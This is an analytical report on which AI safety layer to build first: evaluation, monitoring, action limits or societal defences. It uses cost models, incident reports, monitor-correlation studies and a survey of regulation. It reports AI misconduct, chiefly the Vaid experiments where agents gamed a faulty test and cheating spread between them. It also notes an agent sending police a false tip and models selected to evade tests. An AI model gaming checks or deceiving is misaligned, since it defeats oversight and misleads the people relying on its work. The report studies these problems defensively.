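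| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip, July 2026 | Internet open; instructions didn't cover forms | The police spam filter stopped it; Anthropic found it after 72 days | Anthropic's new detection measures, according to its own tests |

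## How the first layer depends on the deployment

In two of the worst incidents of 2026, any one of several missing measures would probably have stopped the agents. This fits the view that no layer should come first, because safety needs several at once.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares using several independent safeguards to protecting against infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they lower the risk substantially. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 2025, applies the same idea to models that could do AI research about as well as human experts. It proposes about half a dozen largely independent ways to catch a misaligned model, because no single method is reliable enough.

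A limited budget still forces an organisation to choose which layer to build first. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes that the principle leaves open which layers an organisation should build and whether they cover enough of the risks. Anthropic's essay also sets an order, with audits before release as the "primary bumpers" and monitoring after release as the secondary ones. When an audit finds a problem, the developer rewinds part of the training and tries again. That order suits a company that trains its own models, but a company that rents its model can't rewind the training.

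### A small version of every layer

Supporters of building several layers at once can reply that a minimal version of each may be better than a complete version of one. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) advises organisations to bring all eight of its basic security measures to the same level of maturity before raising any of them further, because the measures complement one another.

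The refund shop can test this reply with the loss model. Its complete cap removes 90% of the loss, its complete monitoring 80% and its complete evaluation 50%. Suppose that a crude version of each takes one week and removes 60%, 30% and 20%. The shop builds the three crude versions first and then completes them, counting four weeks to a month:

| Work | Time | Loss per month during the work |
|---|---|---|
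| Crude cap | 1 week | $50,000 |
| Crude monitoring | 1 week | $20,000 |
| Crude evaluation | 1 week | $14,000 |
| Completing the cap | 3 weeks | $11,200 |
| Completing evaluation | 7 weeks | $2,800 |
| Completing monitoring | 15 weeks | $1,750 |

The shop loses about $40,900 over the seven months, compared with $70,000 when it completes one layer at a time. Most of the saving comes from having a crude cap after one week instead of a complete one after four. The shop would lose $47,500 if it built the crude cap and then completed each layer in turn.

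So the reply is largely right, as long as the first week of work on a layer achieves much more than the tenth. The ordering rule still applies, but it should compare the next piece of work in each layer instead of whole layers. Under that rule, the shop here would complete the cap before doing any testing, which saves another $500.

Crude layers are much less useful against a model or person that looks for gaps. A refund agent that misreads a price won't try to get around a crude refund cap, but a misaligned model or a determined fraudster might find the gap in every crude layer. Anthropic's essay predicts that half a dozen methods will be enough only if a developer puts substantial production effort into each.

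### Which layers depend on others

Some layers do nothing until another piece exists. The table lists these dependencies as strict, to distinguish them from pieces that only make a layer work better.

| Layer | What it needs | Kind of dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking monitor | A point where the action waits, and the authority to refuse it | Strict |
| After-the-fact monitor | Someone who can stop the agent or undo its actions | Strict for preventing harm, but not for learning from records |
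| Limit on actions | A list of the agent's tools and the harms they make possible | Strict, though a broad limit needs only a short list |
| Means to undo an action | Someone who notices the mistake in time | Strict |
| Evaluation of safeguards | Safeguards to test | Strict |
| Evaluation of the agent itself | Someone willing to act on the result | Strict |
| Any monitor | Examples of bad behaviour, from tests or real use | Helpful |
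| Any monitor or limit | An agent with few tools and narrow access | Helpful |

Most of the strict dependencies require only small pieces of work. A shop can list its agent's tools in a few days and decide in one meeting who may switch the agent off. These dependencies are therefore little help in deciding which complete layer to build first, but they rule out some bad plans, such as spending four months on a monitor before anyone has the authority to act on its alarms.

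Undo and after-the-fact monitoring depend on each other, as with the watched agent and the reversible one. The shop can build either first, but it should count them as one item in the ordering rule, as it did with the list of tools and the cap.

Evaluation and monitoring aren't deadlocked in this way, because a monitor's builders can write a few examples by hand instead of waiting for tests to supply them. They can then build a first version and let the testers attack it.

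Following the last row of the table can save a lot of work. Koch argues that checks on a running agent work best once its designers have narrowed what it can do. For example, a rule that permits orders only from approved suppliers is much easier to enforce on an agent with only purchasing tools. If it can also send email and run code, the company has to consider every other way the agent could place an order. This is a good reason to cut permissions before building a monitor, even when the monitor will eventually prevent more harm.

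### When two layers miss the same cases

The case for using several safety layers depends on their failures being independent. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, 1% of harmful actions (10% × 10%) get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% get past both, and the second layer adds nothing.

Most real pairs probably lie somewhere in between. If each layer misses a share p, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then:

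share missed by both = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

If p is 10%, the combined miss rate is 1% + 9% × φ, so a correlation of φ = 0.3 raises it from 1% to 3.7%.

The difference between independent and correlated failures grows quickly as organisations add layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

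Dung and Mai compare seven ways of making a model safe through its training or design. They conclude that the methods easiest to add to today's models have almost all of their weaknesses in common. Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it tentative. They leave out evaluation and monitoring but consider both promising additions because both work so differently from training.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the correlation for checks on agents' actions. It used 560 actions that a good check should block, a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and several AI judges. In this report's terms, the rules are action-level controls and the judges are blocking monitors.

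| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers. For the two judges, this number is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, and for the rules and one judge together it is about two.

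This is the most direct evidence for building two different kinds of layer rather than two versions of one, but it has limits. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. Nobody was trying to get past the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write actions that none of them matched. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a set that dealt largely with cloud computing and other areas they weren't designed for.

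A weaker layer can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the shop has an AI judge that misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding a second judge that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.43 as in Yang's pair, would lower the combined miss rate to 4.9%. Adding a crude set of rules that misses 30%, but whose misses are independent of the judge's, would lower it to 3%. Conversely, Yang found that extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through.

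Layers can also become correlated through use. Anthropic's essay warns that a developer who retrains a model until it passes a set of tests may end up selecting a model that evades them. If every attempt produced a misaligned model with a 5% chance of passing the whole set, the chance that one would pass within ten attempts would be about 40%. The essay suggests that a developer with many excellent and varied tests might retrain thousands of times without much damage, while one with only two or three tests could fail after a few attempts.

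### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to satisfy the test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

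Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, which had no "accepted" labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

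An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The choice of model mattered much more than catching the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

An evaluation has to include a shared record if the deployed agents will have one. A developer that tested this OpenAI model one agent at a time would expect about 70 cheats from 1,000 agents, but it might get 940 if those agents worked in teams and each saw one accepted cheat.

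The experiments show much less about safety layers. Vaid studied agents that do the work, and the spread of cheating among them is not evidence that a monitor and a payment cap fail on the same cases. One result points the other way: the reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, although it ran on the same model as the agents it was checking. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test.

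The results do suggest one way that a failure in one layer could make the other layers' work harder. When the automated check accepted a cheat, more agents went on to cheat. The loss model uses separate numbers for the rate of harmful attempts and the share not stopped, but in a team of agents, one missed attempt could lead to many more. If the shop's refund agents could all read a list of approved refunds, they might treat a single wrong approval as a precedent. Keeping such lists away from the agents is a simple precaution, although Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading.

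### Four deployments

The best order changes with what a system can do, how serious a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it, which are roughly the factors Partnership on AI uses to decide where monitoring matters most. The loss model gives these orders for four very different deployments:

| Deployment | Order | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools, with a billion users | Evaluation, monitoring, limits | Attackers keep finding ways around the fixes |
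| Office agent whose actions are mostly reversible | Monitoring, limits, evaluation | A rare irreversible action causes much of the expected loss |
| Model with downloadable weights | Evaluation; the other layers pass to whoever runs the model | A similar model is already available to download |
| Agent in medicine or infrastructure | Limits, evaluation, monitoring | Refusing an action is about as dangerous as allowing it |

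#### A chatbot without tools

Most action-level controls don't apply to a chatbot that only writes text, and people can't approve its answers either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls human review impractical in chat applications with millions of users because the decisions happen too quickly.

Reviewing only suspicious answers wouldn't solve this. If a filter flagged 0.05% of a billion answers a day, the share that Anthropic's newest classifiers block, people would have to review 500,000 answers daily. If each took five minutes, the company would need about 5,200 reviewers, so its monitor has to block answers automatically.

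Evaluation works unusually well for chat assistants. A test conversation can closely resemble a real one because it doesn't need simulated tools, such as a payment processor, that could reveal the test to the model. One fix to the model also improves every later conversation. Suppose that testing and fixing removes 60% of the harm in one month, an automatic filter removes 80% in two months, and limits such as age restrictions remove 10% in half a month. Dividing the harm removed by the time taken gives 60%, 40% and 20% per month, so evaluation comes first.

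The filter still has to follow soon, because even 3 million test conversations without a failure would not rule out up to 1,000 harmful answers a day.

The filter should come first instead if testing and fixing removes less than 40% of the harm. That could easily happen when most of the harm comes from people who misuse the chatbot on purpose, because they keep looking for new methods after release. A developer can usually update a filter to block these methods faster than it can retrain the model. The filter should also come first if the developer can reuse one from an earlier model and connect it within a few days.

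A staged release is a limit the developer can set up almost immediately. Opening the chatbot to 1% of users removes about 99% of the harm but also about 99% of the benefit. A staged release works best as a partial pause while the developer builds the other layers.

#### An office agent

An agent that edits documents, arranges meetings and files email for a company's staff might take 20,000 actions a month and make 40 mistakes. If each mistake costs $50 when nobody corrects it, the company loses at most $2,000 a month. If a team that costs $20,000 a month spent two months on an evaluation that halved this loss, the company would need 40 months to recover the $40,000.

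The office software already keeps old versions of files, so the company mostly needs someone to notice the mistakes. It could send each employee a daily list of the agent's changes, with a button to reverse them. If this took a week to build and removed 60% of the loss, it would be a much better use of that week than narrowing the agent's permissions, which might remove only 10% because most of the mistakes involve files the agent is supposed to edit.

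Even if most actions are reversible, the few that aren't may cause much of the loss. For example, nobody can take back a confidential document after an outsider has read it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give two examples of excessive access that could easily occur in this deployment, a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

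Suppose that such a leak would cost $500,000 and that narrower permissions would prevent 95% of leaks. The company should then narrow permissions first if the agent would otherwise leak a document more than once in about 9.5 million actions, which is one leak in 40 years at 20,000 actions a month. The company can't measure a rate that low, so narrowing permissions first would be sensible anyway. This would delay the daily list by one week and cost the company about $300.

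#### A model with downloadable weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the developer can't recall those copies or make sure that anyone installs a fix, and that users can remove the safeguards. The developer's own monitoring and limits therefore remove almost none of the loss after release, however much it spends on them, so it has to rely almost entirely on evaluation before release.

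The value of a test can be large, as an example with invented figures shows. A release would bring $20 million in benefits, but there is a 5% chance that someone could modify the model and cause $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million, so the developer should not release the model untested. If the developer could monitor the model and withdraw it after a tenth of the harm had occurred, the expected harm would be $5 million, and even an untested release would be worthwhile.

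Now suppose the developer can run a test that costs $1 million, catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. If the developer releases the model only if it passes, it gains about $6 million on average. If the test caught fewer than two-thirds of dangerous models, keeping the model private would still be better.

The test has to cover modified versions of the model as well as the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends this and cites OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models as an example. OpenAI reported that versions fine-tuned for harmful purposes did not reach its high capability thresholds. If a model fails, the developer has to change the model itself, because a user can leave out a separate filter. According to the report, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added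 after training.

A developer might instead offer the model through its own service for a few months and monitor it there. This could reveal mistakes that ordinary users run into, but it would provide little evidence about how modified copies behave, since users of the service can't remove the safeguards.

Evaluation is much less useful if an equally capable model can already be downloaded. If that leaves only a 0.5% chance that this release adds $1 billion of harm, the expected harm falls to $5 million, and the developer could reasonably release the model without the test. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

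Unlike the model's developer, a refund shop that downloads the model and runs its own copy can still set a payment cap and read its logs, so the order in which it builds the safety layers doesn't change. It may need its own filters more urgently, because no provider is watching for misuse.

#### An agent in medicine or infrastructure

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, a hospital wouldn't let an agent order drugs, and a utility wouldn't let one operate valves. But the agencies also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, so some organisations will need to know which safety layer to build first.

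Suppose a hospital agent prepares 10,000 drug orders a month, and ten of them contain a dangerous overdose. If the ordering software enforced a maximum dose for each drug, it would stop eight of the ten. A monitor that reads the records the next morning might find all ten, but by then the patients would have taken the drugs. The hospital should therefore build the dose limits first, and any monitor it adds has to be able to block an order before the patient takes the drug.

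Evaluation comes second because the hospital should find the agent's mistakes before they injure patients. It can run the agent on last year's orders, then let it suggest doses for a few months while the staff continue to set doses without following its suggestions. This tests the agent on real cases without putting anyone at risk.

A pharmacist's approval would be another useful limit, but the hospital shouldn't rely on it alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system more than one should.

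All of this assumes that refusing an action is safe. Some patients need unusually high doses, and the limit might delay 20 of those doses a month. If each delay had a 5% chance of causing harm as serious as an overdose, the limit would cause one such harm and prevent eight. If the chance were above 40%, the limit would cause more harm than it prevented. Similarly, if an agent controls a dam, keeping a gate closed during a flood can be as dangerous as opening it at the wrong time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that a sandbox isn't always possible when a system has to act directly in the world. In such cases evaluation should come first, because the operator can't set a sensible limit until it knows how often each kind of error occurs.

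Even in infrastructure, some harmful actions can be undone for a while. The agencies describe an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Staff can switch the updates back on, so a daily check would usually be enough. Other actions need approval in advance. TechInformed reports that the agencies' examples include system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The agencies also recommend that a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, which protects the records needed for monitoring after the fact.

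## What is scarcest for society as a whole

Each of these orders suits an organisation that wants to protect its own deployment. A government allocating a safety budget, a foundation awarding grants or an engineer choosing an employer faces a different problem, because society is also affected by AI systems that careless or hostile people run.

Suppose 1,000 shops use refund agents like the one in the loss model. Of these, 900 have built the payment cap and lose $5,000 a month each. The other 100 have no safety layers and lose $50,000 each, which makes up $5 million of the $9.5 million total. If the 900 careful shops all added evaluation, they would save about $2.3 million a month for 1,800 months of work. If the 100 careless shops each built a cap, they would save $4.5 million a month for 100 months of work, or 36 times as much per month of building. The bottleneck for the shops as a group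 is therefore the first layer at shops that have none, even though each careful shop's own bottleneck is its second layer.

A careless shop pays for the refunds its agent issues by mistake. But when the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer bears most of the harm, so the shop has less reason to prevent it. Someone who uses an agent to commit fraud wants the harm to happen and will remove any safety layer that gets in the way.

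### How much of each layer exists

The use of agents is growing faster than the means to keep them safe. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that 65% of businesses use autonomous agents. About 70% of banks do, but fewer than 12% of banks describe their AI governance as well defined and properly resourced.

**Evaluation.** The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that the developers of 25 had published no results from their own safety tests. It found no information about outside testing for 23. An unpublished test can still protect users, so these figures measure how much a customer or regulator can check, not how much testing developers do.

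Outside evaluators have gained access at the largest developers. Anthropic promised them "employee-like access" this autumn, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully kept its promise, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. Even full access at two companies would leave out most of the agents in the index.

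Srikumar and Nguyen say that regulators and developers now broadly agree that agents need real-time monitoring, but that nobody has mature infrastructure for doing it at scale. In March an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. Srikumar and Nguyen also criticize companies for deciding what to monitor by engineering budget instead of risk.

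One missing piece is a shared format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and which data it read. A shop whose agent passes through three companies' software can't create one alone, however much it spends. Developing the format is therefore a good use of public money or of an industry body's time.

**Control of consequences.** The shortage is mostly of people who set limits, because a simple limit takes little work to build. In 2025, the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, and the company Credo AI surveyed more than 670 professionals. About 77% of organisations said they were working on AI governance, and roughly half of the people doing that work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. They can write a rule that every agent must have minimal permissions, but the rule prevents nothing until an engineer changes the permissions.

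**Society's own defences.** Some defences belong to none of the three layers because they protect the people and institutions that an AI system might harm, whoever runs it. Writers often call this resilience. ITPro reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it, but the more than 50 experts ITPro consulted couldn't agree on what the word means. A backup team took it to mean restoring damaged files, while a governance team took it to mean having proof for regulators.

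*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds the same gap in American critical infrastructure, where organisations are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

### What laws and proposals make binding

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, including by attacking them, and report serious incidents. For high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring, a provider must assess the system before selling it. A deployer must monitor how the system works, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027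 for uses like these.

The Act therefore places the duty to evaluate mainly on developers and the duty to monitor on deployers. A refund agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, so the shop could run it with no cap and nobody reading its logs and still comply.

Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, begins by advising organisations to assess and limit risks in advance by restricting what an agent can do and which tools and data it can reach. It then covers human accountability, technical controls such as testing and monitoring, and users' responsibilities. Of the measures described here, it comes closest to putting control of consequences first, but it is voluntary.

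In the United States, legislation has largely stalled, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, though that could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has outlined five principles for a law on the most advanced models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes what they would require:

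- Developers would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

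Most of this is evaluation, plus the legal power to act on a bad result, which evaluation otherwise lacks. The waiting period isn't itself a safety layer, but it would give developers time to build the layers.

How often the government would block a model depends on the threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic draft from October, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a rule would concentrate on catastrophes and do little about 2,000 separate incidents costing $500,000 each, although these would also total $1 billion.

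Congressman Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control, criticizes the plan because he thinks slowing development is not enough. thezvi supports the plan's principles but doubts that its tests and audits would constrain developers. A developer could probably game a risk report, and Anthropic has written one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps another for its own decisions.

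Amodei would also keep existing liability law, under which a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Liability receives less attention than the five principles but may matter more to ordinary deployments. If a shop had to compensate customers for leaked addresses, it would have a reason to restrict its agent's access even if no law required the restriction.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, is not binding. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and agree to alert one another to serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

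| Law or proposal | What it puts first | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Evaluation | Their developers, since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Evaluation before sale, monitoring in use | Providers and deployers, once the duties apply |
| Singapore's framework | Control of consequences | Nobody |
| Amodei's principles | Evaluation, with power to block | Developers of the most advanced models, if Congress agrees |
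| Paris Call | Evaluation and incident alerts | Nobody |

Evaluation probably comes first in so many of these because it is the easiest layer to regulate. A government can find the few companies that train the most capable models and ask each for a report, but it would struggle to inspect the permissions of a million agents. That is a sensible reason to start with evaluation, but it doesn't show that evaluation is the bottleneck. Duties on developers also don't stop a person who downloads a model from removing its safeguards.

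### The argument for putting society's own defences first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad set of defences against AI risks, of which aligning the models is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and say that it must become central. The essay, which announces a new research organisation, doesn't set out the argument in full, but the case rests on two premises:

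1. Capable models will reach people whom no developer's safeguards bind.
2. Defences at the receiving end work whoever deployed the system.

"Central" could mean that resilience gets the largest share of effort, or only that it gets a much larger share than now. The premises easily support the second meaning. The first also requires that resilience prevent more harm per dollar than tests, monitors and limits would.

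onepercentrule, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a commentary on a research paper of the same name, gives the idea more structure. The paper divides society's responses into avoidance, defence and remedy. For fraud against the refund shop, avoidance would mean making the fraud harder to attempt, for example by prosecuting people who sell tools for it. Defence would mean stopping an attempt from succeeding, such as by inspecting returned headphones before paying. Remedy would mean repairing the damage, as when an insurer covers the loss. The commentary's own examples of remedy are much larger, such as restarting a power grid after an attack or rerunning an election that a faked video had swung.

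### How soon anyone can run a capable model

The first premise depends on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they trail the best publicly available closed models. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a closed model reached the same score on an index built to compare models over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

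The gap had been only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an estimate made just after a release looks smaller than one made just before the next. Other estimates are mostly longer:

| Source | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
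| Mozilla, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months |

The first figure comes from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) based its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, and its split between public and private ones may explain much of the disagreement. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the longer lag on private tests is probably more accurate for unfamiliar tasks.

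The lag could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it might reach nine months for Chinese models, because the United States has tightened access to advanced chips and American developers have made it harder to train a rival model on their models' outputs. Even so, these estimates imply that if a closed model can do something dangerous today, a downloadable model will be able to do it within a year.

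Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days per generation would use up a three-month lead after one or two generations if open-weight developers kept up their pace. They might well slow down too, since they partly learn from the leaders. Amodei combines the proposal with tighter export controls and, according to thezvi, thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

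The wide availability of open-weight models also helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese news report. Hugging Face instead used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. Rules that kept such models away from attackers would also have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM.

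### What defences at the receiving end can do

The incidents of 2026 support the second premise well. A police spam filter stopped the false homicide tip, a reviewer on an open-source project rejected malicious code, and a software registry removed a malicious package within about an hour. All three defenses worked without identifying the model involved.

The refund shop can do the same against customers who use AI to write false complaints and generate fake photographs. If it pays only after staff have received the headphones and found them broken, it doesn't matter how convincing the complaint was or whether a person wrote it. This rule would also have stopped many false claims before AI existed, so the shop risks little if its forecasts about AI are wrong.

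However, each defence covers only one kind of harm. Inspecting returned goods does not protect someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned. A payment cap is also narrow, but the shop has to consider only its own agent's three tools, whereas society has to consider everything anyone might attempt.

Some existing defences are also getting weaker. When software makers publish a fix for a security flaw, they also show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Software makers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would help against every attacker, including those who use a model with no safeguards.

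### Harms without recovery and defences that take years

An insurer can repay a stolen refund, but some harms, such as deaths from an engineered disease, cannot be undone. This is a strong objection to relying on remedy, but a weaker one to relying on defence, since better ventilation and earlier detection of outbreaks could prevent many of the deaths.

Even good defences may not be enough for the worst harms. A defence that stops 99% of attempts still lets ten out of 1,000 succeed. Ten false $60 refunds would cost a shop $600, but ten successful attempts to start a pandemic would be a catastrophe. For harms like this, society also has to keep the number of attempts very low, and developers' safeguards, tests before release and limits on access all help to do so. Anyone who expects most of the danger to come from a few such events has good reason to put evaluation first for the most capable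 models, as Amodei does.

Many of society's defences also take years to build. A rough way to see the problem is:

months of exposure = months to build the defence − months of head start − lag of open-weight models

Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build and work begins when a closed model first shows the dangerous ability. With a lag of three months, society is exposed for 21 months. With a lag of ten months, it is exposed for 14. Starting work a year earlier would cut the exposure with the three-month lag to nine months. So for slow defences, when work starts matters more than which estimate of the lag is right.

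Encryption is a current example. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that, following recent advances in codebreaking, the American government and eight large companies are urging everyone to move quickly to methods that quantum computers can't break. Official American standards for such methods have existed since 2024, which gave this defence a head start, but many organisations still haven't switched.

The objection is particularly awkward for Kapoor and colleagues because they also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. They expect this to slow AI's effects on society. But a hospital that takes five years to adopt a useful AI system may take just as long to replace its insecure software, while a criminal group can adopt AI without a committee's approval. Kapoor and colleagues do call for institutional reform, which would help if it came quickly enough.

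Slow defences may therefore need to start first, even if they never receive the largest share of the budget. This reverses the ordering rule's usual advice to finish quick layers first. The rule is meant for one team that builds one layer at a time, but a country can have one group replacing encryption while thousands of shops write payment caps.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about where the harm will come from. Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If most of the danger comes from the newest models in their first months, when few companies have them, rules for those companies should come first. But those rules will already have become much less effective if most of the danger comes from what many people do with year-old models.

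### Where safety experts should work

The same disagreement affects careers. Some people think AI safety experts should work mainly at the laboratories that develop the models, and others think they should spread out among the organisations that use them.

Some safety work can happen only at an AI lab or with its cooperation. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, earlier versions from its training and a lot of computing power. A lab can also see attacks across all its customers, while each customer sees only those against itself. A single improvement to a model reaches everyone who uses it. Perhaps only a few dozen people do fundamental work on protecting models and the systems that train them, so one more could make a real difference.

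The case for spreading out is that a laboratory doesn't know what its customers will connect to the model. It can't decide whether a hospital's agent needs to see every patient's record, or notice that a triage system treats one group of patients badly. Other industries assign some of this responsibility to the user. In 2011, American regulators told banks to manage the risks of the financial models they used, including models they had bought. Airlines run their own safety programmes even though the manufacturer has tested the aircraft, and hospitals report side effects that a drug's trials were too small to reveal.

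These precedents show that operators need some expertise, but not where the next expert would do the most good. Aircraft makers also employ many safety engineers, and aviation had decades to work out how to divide expertise between makers and operators. Someone could accept every precedent and still argue that the most specialised people belong in the laboratories.

In this example with invented figures, the answer depends on how many shops lack a payment cap. A specialist at a laboratory spends a year making a model request 1% fewer wrong refunds. If 10,000 shops use the model and each loses $5,000 a month to wrong refunds, this saves $500,000 a month. Another specialist spends the year visiting shops that have no payment cap and builds one cap a month. Each cap saves $45,000 a month, so the savings start in the first month and reach $540,000 a month by the end of the year. If only five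 such shops existed, the laboratory work would have been the better choice.

The skills aren't interchangeable. Setting refund limits would waste the skills of someone who can find signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and most people who could set those limits well have no training in research on models' internals. The low share of banks with well-resourced governance suggests that deployers are short of ordinary engineers who understand permissions. Laboratories and the outside groups that check their work are short of researchers who can study models' internals, who are much rarer than those engineers.

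A third group of employers, the companies whose services many deployments share, gets less attention in this dispute. An engineer at a payment processor could make a daily refund cap the default for every merchant. That would protect the 100 careless shops without anyone visiting them, and would work just as well for a shop whose agent runs on a downloaded model.
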